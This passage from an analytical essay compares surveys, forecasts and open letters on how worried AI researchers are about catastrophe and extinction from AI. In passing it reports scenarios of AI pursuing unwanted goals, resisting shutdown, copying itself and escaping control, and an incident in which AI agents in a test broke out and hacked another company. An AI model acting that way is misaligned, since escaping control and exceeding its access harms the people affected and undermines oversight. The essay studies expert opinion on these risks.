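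Complaints about hype are harder to interpret. Company researchers may be unusually frank about their own industry's exaggerations, or some of the 7% may have been objecting to talk of extinction. The second reading would fit one respondent in this category, who complained both that people "overhype" AI and that they see it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

The environmental result looks most like self-interest, because AI companies' data centres use a great deal of electricity and water. But the two groups differed by only two percentage points, and hardly anyone in either group chose the subject.

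The groups gave similar answers to several other questions. Similar shares of each thought that most people don't understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Among academics, 47% said AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their work, as did 43% of industry researchers. That rule would cost the companies money, so industry researchers don't seem to take their employers' side on everything.

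The UCL result is a second piece of evidence that working in industry doesn't make researchers more afraid of extinction. But "industry" here, as in the AI Impacts surveys, covers far more than the frontier companies, so we can learn little from either about the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The argument over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately chose not to ask for probabilities. They argue that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, when nobody has the evidence to forecast an event like human extinction. In their view, asking for a probability also hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and naming "human extinction" in the question prevents respondents from deciding for themselves which risks are important. They cite sociological research suggesting that the people closest to a technology are usually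 less certain about it than those one step removed.

Several AI researchers raised related objections in Scientific American to the 2023 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. With that assumption built in, he said, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without describing how it would happen, and called such vague notions a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems.

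Dietterich's point about the assumption applies only to the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. In 2023, 38% of respondents to that question gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 41% to 51% for the three versions of the extinction question, which don't contain the assumption. If the assumption were inflating the results, the long-run question should have produced the highest figure.

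Van Erven is right that most of the questions don't describe a mechanism. The loss-of-control version at least names a cause, but its 51% is only slightly higher than the figure for the general version, so naming a cause made little difference.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made a different complaint, that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there may well rank the risks differently. The UCL survey partly fills this gap by including social scientists. It did produce a low figure for extinction, but the change of question probably explains much more of the difference than the change of sample.

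Critics also link the survey's wording to its funding. AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that such funding is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please its funders, and that much of the survey's money goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. She also points out that she has published a detailed case against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. The UCL team has its own outlook, and presents its result as a "corrective" to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. Each team asked the question that mattered most to it, which is a good reason to read the two surveys together.

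Grace gives two main reasons for asking researchers to guess. First, people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would reassure the public if it were true. Even unreliable guesses are enough to show that it is false. Second, governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate a technology or speed it up depends on a guess about what the technology will do. She would rather know what thousands of well-informed people think than rely on the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

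Her first reason is enough when the question is who is worried. Respondents can be concerned without having carried out a careful risk analysis, and Dietterich may be right that most of them hadn't.

A more serious problem is that the survey answers might not accurately reflect what people believe, because the wording of a question can change the answers. This is called a framing effect, and Grace and colleagues recount an example that Ezra Karger and colleagues found among members of the public with college degrees. Estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when people were shown the odds of some other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage.

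If AI researchers reacted in the same way, "5%" might mean little more than "unlikely, but not impossible". Grace doubts that they would, because someone who believed the chance was one in a million would probably write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how the many answers of 10% and above could all stand for tiny numbers. She also knows of only one study that has found the effect. These arguments are reasonable, but an experiment would be better. AI Impacts could show the lightning example to a random half of its respondents and see whether their estimates are much lower than those of the other half.

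The wording of the UCL question, "one thing" that "most worries you", favours whatever comes to mind first, which may be something the respondent saw in the news that week. It also leaves out any worry that came a close second.

### How the two results fit together

A hundred researchers could all think that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and be certain that it is already spreading misinformation. If a survey asked them for the probability of extinction, they would all answer 10%, but if it asked for their single greatest worry, they might all answer "misinformation". A newspaper could truthfully report either that all of them see a substantial risk of extinction or that none of them names it as their main worry.

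Real researchers are less uniform, but AI Impacts' 2023 data show the same pattern. Besides the questions about catastrophe, the survey presented 1,345 of its respondents with eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each one deserved over the next 30 years. Grace and colleagues report these shares for "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
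| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |

Grace and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern". One close to advanced AI risk, in which a powerful AI system whose goals are not set right causes a catastrophe, came seventh, below biased hiring systems and other injustices. A related scenario, in which powerful AI with the wrong goals leaves people with less say over decisions, came tenth.

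Researchers in the survey were more concerned about misinformation than about extinction, even though critics accuse the survey of overstating how much they fear extinction. If AI Impacts had asked them to name one main worry, probably few would have chosen extinction. Grace makes a similar point in the FAQ, writing that AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about other issues.

Many researchers were concerned even about the scenarios that ranked low. In a separate summary, AI Impacts noted that at least a third of respondents thought each of the eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern. If 86% were seriously concerned about false information and 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, at least 24% must have done both, which is most of the 38%.

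As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, answers to the scenario question don't show whether respondents thought a scenario deserved concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. False information probably came first because it is almost certain to happen.

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked about importance and urgency separately. It summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they generally didn't think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Someone with both views would have treated the danger as serious in an AI Impacts survey and could easily have written about jobs or bias in UCL's box.

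The same combination appears in newer data. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, which is a threshold far below extinction.

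AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design or the ability to copy itself, had the highest average probability estimate, 21.5%. Yet when Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, only 21.6% included it. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power and disinformation. The comparison isn't perfect, because experts estimated probabilities only for risks they knew well, whereas everyone chose a top three. But it shows again that answers vary widely when people are asked about their greatest worries, even among those who think several kinds of catastrophe are fairly likely.

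One could object that anyone who really believed in a 10% chance of extinction should worry about it most, since extinction would be far worse than fake videos. The UCL answers would then show what researchers truly think, and they would have given the 10% figure only because a survey asked for one.

The objection is partly right. It is easy to write "10%", and only about a tenth of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 said they had thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. For many of the others, the number is probably a rough guess rather than a conviction that affects their daily lives. But people don't usually worry in proportion to probability times harm. Many think a nuclear war is possible and still spend more time worrying about their jobs. AI Impacts' general question also has no deadline, so a respondent could expect the danger to be a century away. It would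 be wrong to count these researchers as seeing no danger just because they loosely hold the belief that AI might end humanity.

Scott Alexander's claim fares about equally well on either measure. The share of researchers who are concerned ranges from about half to about one in thirty, depending on the question, but the comparison between universities and industry hardly changes.

### Other surveys of hopes and worries

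Researchers can be both worried and enthusiastic about AI. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The British public was much less positive in a 2023 government survey, with figures of 57% and 28%. But when asked to choose from a list of possible harms, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

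Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) looked more closely at this mixture of hope and worry. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%, and used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
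| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. This helps explain why surveys can describe the same profession as alarmed or optimistic, depending on whether the questions are about risks or benefits.

A 2023 survey by the polling firm Generation Lab, which Grace and colleagues describe, is useful because it covered only academics. Of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17% were pessimistic. AI Impacts' survey that year found a similar level of optimism, with 68% of respondents thinking good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

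The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts also found that experts were more optimistic about AI than the public was. But both groups wanted more regulation, so people can be optimistic about AI and still want limits on what companies do. Most of UCL's respondents likewise thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI research priorities.

The AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, published a survey of 475 of its members in 2025. Of these, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Doubt that scaling will produce AGI sometimes makes people less worried. UCL's respondents who doubted that AGI was inevitable, for example, rarely named existential risk. But the 76% figure doesn't measure concern, because a member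 could expect AGI to come from a new method and still think it dangerous.

The most recent survey is a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. It ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026, and all the participants had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. But when asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose economic and political effects such as the concentration of power. Fewer chose AI systems pursuing goals that people never intended.

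Even so, 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, emphasises that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Nearly 40% wanted to slow it and 15.7% wanted to pause it temporarily. In AI Impacts' late 2024 round, only 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic.

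The Cybernews poll is too weak to establish a sharp rise in support for slowing down. With 103 participants, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even if they were a perfect random sample. AI Impacts also asked which pace would make people feel optimistic, not what anyone should do about it. The Cybernews poll began only weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when warnings about extinction were widely reported, which may have affected both the answers and who chose to respond. The poll also provides little evidence about employers, because only about 24 participants worked outside universities if their share was the same as in the UCL survey.

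## What goes with concern besides the employer

Company researchers were not more worried about extinction than academics in either of the two largest surveys, so a person's employer is a poor guide to how worried they are. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk. AI models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and the human authors checked it.

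Other traits also go with concern, especially expecting AGI and specialising in AI safety. It is harder to say what causes what, because researchers may become worried by working on AI safety or may just as easily choose the field because they are already worried.

### Expecting powerful AI

In the UCL survey, about half the researchers thought AGI was inevitable and a quarter disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of the believers named existential risk or alignment as their one main worry, compared with 1% of the non-believers. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the believers and 10% of the non-believers. The team found no difference close to this size between researchers at universities and those at companies.

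Still, about 95% of the people who expected AGI named a different worry. They were also much more likely than the others to say AI should advance as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI seems to go with enthusiasm as well as fear.

This comparison is between different people, so another trait, such as what they read, could explain both their expectations and their worries. It is better to ask the same people about two different futures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. They are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and company staff, and 20 of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when the panel began.

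In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers for two scenarios:

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 5% | 10% |

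The same experts considered both slow and rapid progress, so their employers and temperaments can't explain the gap between their answers. Their beliefs about how far AI will get seem to affect how dangerous they think it is. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, since being asked about both scenarios together invites people to give different answers.

If AI companies spread fear by convincing their staff that AGI is near, company staff should expect faster progress than everyone else. In the panel's first three rounds, the four professions made similar forecasts about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. But only about a quarter of the panel's company staff worked at the five firms above, so a difference confined to the frontier companies could have gone unnoticed.

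### Where people studied and how much they had thought

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median probability of 10% to extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. Grace and colleagues also found that the Asian-educated group expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else, which may partly explain the difference.

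The evidence for a regional difference isn't very strong, though. On the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region, and the median for an extremely good outcome was higher among Asian-educated respondents, at 15% against 10%. The step from 5% to 10% may also be partly due to respondents answering in round numbers.

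How much people had thought about the question made a similar difference. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little.

One table in the same paper makes this difference look very large, but the table is probably wrong. In it, 71% of those who had thought most gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought least. But another table gives the first group a median of 5% on the same question, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The two tables are also inconsistent on extremely good outcomes.

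The survey's overall result makes the 71% look even less likely:

- 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought most is about 790.
- 34% of the 621 who had thought least is about 211, which brings the total to about 1,001.
- In the whole survey, only about 1,028 people (38% of 2,704) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

That leaves about 27 worried people among the remaining 970, who had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount. It is hard to believe that only 3% of this group were worried when 34% of those who had hardly thought about the subject were. The 71% figure is too doubtful to quote until someone recalculates it from the anonymised answers.

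### Safety researchers and everyone else

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out which beliefs lie behind the disagreement. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of them:

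| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry respondents differ by at most about 0.4 points on any of the four statements, and industry respondents are less worried on three of them. Safety researchers differ from academics by as much as 1.7 points. Answers in this survey varied much more with what people worked on than with whether they worked at a company.

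The groups were very small. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements, and the industry averages are consistent with 14 people. A gap of 1.7 points is too big to attribute to chance even with seven people, but the seven can't represent safety researchers in general. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the survey.

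Even so, safety researchers are very likely more worried than their colleagues. A company that hires many of them will have an unusually worried staff even if its salaries change nobody's mind.

An older survey separated frontier company staff from other respondents. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies building AGI should do, and 51 replied. On average they agreed with all 50 proposed practices, which included outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. Company staff agreed more strongly than the other two groups. The survey measured a hand-picked group's support for safety measures, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

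Field sees two worldviews behind the ratings. People with the "AI as controllable tool" view think of AI as software we can switch off, believe the risks are overstated and want AGI sooner. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

These beliefs tend to go together, but Field found the two clusters by correlating statements, not by sorting people into camps, and many respondents may be somewhere in between. For example, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

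Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. The term was new to 63% of respondents, or they had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract states that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

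People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was weak (-0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The contrast was bigger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI that is more capable than people. Of those who knew this idea, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 people knew it, so the 15% is about four people.

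### Selection or learning

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, reading about AI safety makes people more worried. But familiarity and concern would also be correlated if people who were already worried read more about the subject and took jobs in it. Grace and colleagues warn of the same selection effect in their results on prior thought.

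Field's survey included a small experiment that could have helped to separate the two. A computer assigned each respondent one of four short texts at random:

- a summary of the worry about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell;
- an older warning about technology in general by Bill Joy;
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction, for comparison.

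When respondents rated the nine statements again afterwards, they were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people completed this second rating, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested less than five minutes of reading, which is very different from spending a year on the subject.

A much longer test gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project from the spring of 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

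The sceptics and the worried participants read, argued online and met on video calls for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had only risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't credit the project's arguments for their change of mind.

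These sceptics knew the case for concern and expected powerful AI. They gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Expecting powerful AI may therefore be necessary for worrying about it, but it clearly isn't enough.

The two sides differed more about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction.

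The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the project can't show how someone with no opinion would react to the same arguments. It does show that well-informed people can keep disagreeing by a factor of more than a hundred.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations would change their minds, such as independent testers finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Some evidence suggests that events change opinions more than arguments do. In spring 2026 the expert panel repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The answers use a ten-level scale by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8.

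According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average answer on the size of AI's impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Selection can't explain these changes, because the same 264 people answered both times. But the question was not about AI's danger, and three quarters of the participants moved by no more than one level.

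Selection therefore probably explains more of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else than reading does. A salary can't have caused a worry that someone had before taking the job, though it could make the worry harder to give up later.

### People with no stake in AI

In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who don't build AI or study its dangers for a living, put it at 0.38%. The gap could suggest that only people with a career in AI take the danger seriously.

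The estimates from the tournament's other experts make that less convincing. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave a median of 2%, as Grace and colleagues report, and general existential-risk specialists gave 4.75%. The nuclear and biological specialists have no obvious professional reason to exaggerate the danger of AI, and may even compete with AI researchers for attention and money. Their estimate was much closer to the AI experts' than to the superforecasters', and the margins of error don't overlap with the superforecasters'. Selection is again a possible explanation, since people who spend their careers on catastrophes may be more inclined to expect another one.

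Superforecasters are concerned about some risks from AI. In the 2026 panel, they gave a 70% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics put the chance of AI doing severe harm to humanity within a thousand years at 30%, close to the worried group's 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. The large disagreement is about extinction or a comparable disaster this century.

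### How the forecasts have fared

If one group had predicted AI much better than the others, there would be some reason to trust its view of the danger. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

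| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in both fields expected fast progress, which happened only in AI, so the experts' better AI forecasts don't show that they are also right about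 the danger.

The institute also compared how accurate participants were about AI in 2025 with their beliefs about long-term risks such as extinction, and found essentially no relationship.

AI Impacts' respondents also expected AI to progress much more slowly in mathematics than it has. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025 the expert panel's median estimate was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. AI has since solved some famous open problems.

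Forecasts for a single year have done better. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The same forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the organisers say the group was about right on benchmarks overall but underestimated how fast revenue would grow.

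Even short-term forecasts can quickly become outdated. In its spring 2026 round, the panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the round opened. On 8 May, before the round closed, the testing organisation METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

These errors are about how fast AI improves, and someone who is wrong about that can still be right about whether AI will kill anyone. But the panel's experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely as slow progress does. If researchers in earlier surveys reasoned the same way and expected slower progress than has occurred, they would probably give higher estimates of the danger today. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts have been settled so far to check anyone's reliability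 properly.

### The certainty trough

In the 1990s the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described what he called the "certainty trough". The people who build a technology know its flaws and are unsure of it. People one step away, such as managers and users, see the finished product and are the most confident. People further away, who may distrust the whole enterprise, are also unsure. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology therefore dips in the middle. For AI, this would mean that executives and commentators are more certain of a very good or very bad outcome than the researchers who build it.

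O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support a version of this idea, in which the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. The results don't really show that, because everyone in the UCL survey was a researcher, so there was no group one step away to compare them with. In the comparison with the British public, the public was less sure. Asked whether companies should need permission to train AI on people's work, 25% of the public answered "don't know", against 5% of researchers. This doesn't refute MacKenzie either, because the public is more than one step away and the question was about policy.

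Field's data fit the idea slightly better. The safety researchers had the strongest opinions and were a little less familiar than the other groups with the harder concepts of practical machine learning. If that puts them one step from the technology, their confidence is what MacKenzie would predict. But there were only about seven of them, and they knew the arguments about danger best, so one could just as well call them closest to the question.

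The superforecasters are just as hard to place. Their answer of 0.38% is more confident than one of 3%. This fits the trough if superforecasters are one step away from AI, but contradicts it if they are further away. Anyone who places them after seeing their answers can make the theory fit.

The expert panel could provide a fairer test, because its members give ranges as well as single numbers. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it will come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a range of 26 years. If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, the panel members who work on models at the leading companies should give wider ranges than those who only manage, fund or write about the technology.

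## Public statements, resignations and interviews

The surveys reached thousands of researchers but few people at the frontier companies. Open letters, resignations and interviews include more people from those companies but fewer researchers overall. Hundreds of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken a public position on advanced AI, but all of them chose to do so. Their statements can show that some people in a company are concerned, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

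Silence is even harder to interpret. Someone who hasn't signed a letter may think the danger is imaginary, agree with the letter but dislike one sentence, fear their employer, or not care. Geoffrey Hinton was already concerned when he didn't sign the first big letter of 2023. He told the New York Times that May that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit his job.

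Fear of an employer probably affects some people much more than others. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars who post freely online and openly oppose company strategy. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, which Curi reads as a sign that it will tolerate only some dissent. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Even if that was the whole reason, the news might have made junior engineers more cautious, so the people we hear from are likely to be those who risk the least by speaking.

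### Four joint statements

| Statement | What signatories or authors asked for | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None signed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | All three signed |
| "Managing extreme AI risks", May 2024 | Much more spending on safety, and regulators able to restrict development | None among the 25 authors |
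| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and public support | None signed |

The company heads signed only the statement that required nothing specific of them. The requests that would have required the companies to give something up came mainly from outsiders.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter with 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company at the time. The letter raises several worries, including propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", so it isn't clear from a signature which of them the signatory had in mind. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that not all signatories fully agreed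 with the letter, and that pranksters had added false names in its first days.

The letter's first reference is a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth author. All four rejected the letter within days, arguing that it distracted from harm companies were already doing with AI.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words, calls for preventing human extinction by AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, along with Hinton, Bengio and the three company heads. The center, a research and campaigning non-profit, confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The Decoder, a news site about AI, noted that Yann LeCun and his employer,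 Meta, were missing.

These signatures are better evidence than those on the pause letter because the statement is only about extinction. But it gives no probability, so a researcher who puts the chance at 1% could sign it as sincerely as one who puts it at 50%.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", an article in Science, has far fewer names but a much more detailed argument. Most of its 25 authors were university professors, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell. They warned that AI systems pursuing unwanted goals could escape human control, and that this could lead to human extinction. They asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Co-authors have to agree to every paragraph of an article, so this one shows its 25 authors' views much more precisely than a petition could.

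The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists human extinction last among several dangers in its introduction, after lost jobs, lost freedoms and threats to national security. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates and the world's two most-cited scientists among the signatories, who also included religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right. The number of signatories has since passed 134,000. Most of them can't be AI researchers, so the total is better evidence of concern among the public than among researchers.

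Some of the outsiders behind these documents have since gone further. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, put the chance of losing control in the next few decades at "way above 50%" if there is a "completely unfettered race". David Krueger, a co-author of the Science article who now heads the non-profit Evitable, told the L.A. Times that "we need to stop AI now."

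Sceptics have collected signatures too. In July 2023 more than 1,300 people signed an open letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. The number of signatures on such letters mostly reflects how well each side organised.

### Two letters from company staff

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the OpenAI group stayed anonymous, including four who still worked there. The letter listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. It asked companies to let staff speak more freely by ending contracts that forbid criticism, setting up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not retaliating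 against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had left OpenAI that spring without signing an agreement not to criticise it, and he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take shares from former employees who refused to sign, but before then some may have stayed silent to keep theirs.

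A much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in late July 2026, days after news that AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken out and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Signatories saw "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The blogger thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes the full text.

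akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 names. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. That evening the researcher Andrew Trask divided slightly later counts by the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn, as thezvi reports:

| Company | Share of staff who had signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
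|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

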